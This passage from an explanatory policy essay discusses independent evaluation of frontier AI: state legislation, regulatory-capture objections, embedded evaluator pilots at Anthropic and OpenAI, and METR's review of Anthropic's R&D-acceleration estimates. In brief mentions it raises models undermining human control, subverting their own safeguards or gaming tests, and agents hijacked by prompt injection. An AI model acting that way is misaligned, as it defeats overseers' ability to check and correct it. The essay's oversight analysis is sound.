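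Massachusetts might act sooner. In July 2026, its Senate voted to make outside testing for catastrophic risk compulsory for the most capable models, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January to agree. Even if the provision survives, it might not cover prompt injection against an ordinary business, because its scope is catastrophic risk.

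### Who would gain from the new duties?

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

The economic argument for this objection is that the fixed costs of compliance weigh more on small companies. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spending $200 million a year would take 40% of revenue for a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million. The two companies are investing in a new field, so their spending does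 not indicate the minimum cost of complying with a law, but large companies could influence what regulators come to regard as adequate.

Legislators can reduce this effect with thresholds. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Amodei's earlier proposal applies only to models that took a large amount of computing power to build. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model would normally fall below both thresholds. The thresholds protect competition, but they also leave out many of the companies whose products could suffer prompt injection.

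In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection to Amodei's September essay. He accepts that competition pushes companies to take risks, but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to go public. This is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people with nothing to gain. It doesn't show that outside tests are a bad idea, and government-enforced rules would be harder for Anthropic to drop than its own promises.

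A technical objection may be harder to answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on the available tests only because training taught it to. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise, but can't confirm a claim about something nobody knows how to measure. Prompt injection is easier to measure, because a tester can see whether the agent forwarded the emails.

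### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Two companies are already trying out continuing access for outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, but outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

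In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for its own trial. The terms differ a good deal between arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have employee-like access and can use internal tools | Their own conclusions; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
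| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff have limited access for four months to study training, tests and internal use | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | For six weeks, staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review selected internal tests | Their own report, but nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

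EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's team, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has no veto. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two.

Six people working for four months is about 500 person-days, roughly twenty times the 25 in the draft standard for a Substantial injection test. Apollo will use that time to look only at whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. It will examine what happens during internal use as well as in tests, which a laboratory that has only the finished product can't do. But this assignment gives the team no particular reason to look for prompt injection.

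OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but the company's trial is more limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge. Researchers told NPR that it falls far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether Transluce's staff can see more, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

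The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Developers use these models in their own work before the public sees them, so a new problem might appear in them first. Transluce can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a bank using OpenAI's products wouldn't hear about them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Delaying publication of a working attack is sensible if the delay has an end date.

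The arrangements also differ in funding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its trial, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, which creates the same incentive problem as vendors paying laboratories. It also reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

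### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best early evidence of what outside reviewers can add. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view partly on other evidence, including its own tests.

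The next public report, in August, said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording could be literally true and still mislead readers, as an accurate certificate can if its scope is narrow.

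The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

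Most of METR's team judged that by October, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team worked from records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing such details could make the race between developers more dangerous. But the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

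A company's formal rights over a review don't always predict how much it will remove. Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the older terms that applied let it veto the whole review. The assessment with the deepest access had the heaviest redactions, whereas this review relied only on Anthropic's internal report and so contained less that a competitor could use.

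Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If people at Anthropic already held similar views, the review mainly helped outsiders, who until then could rely only on the wording of the August report.
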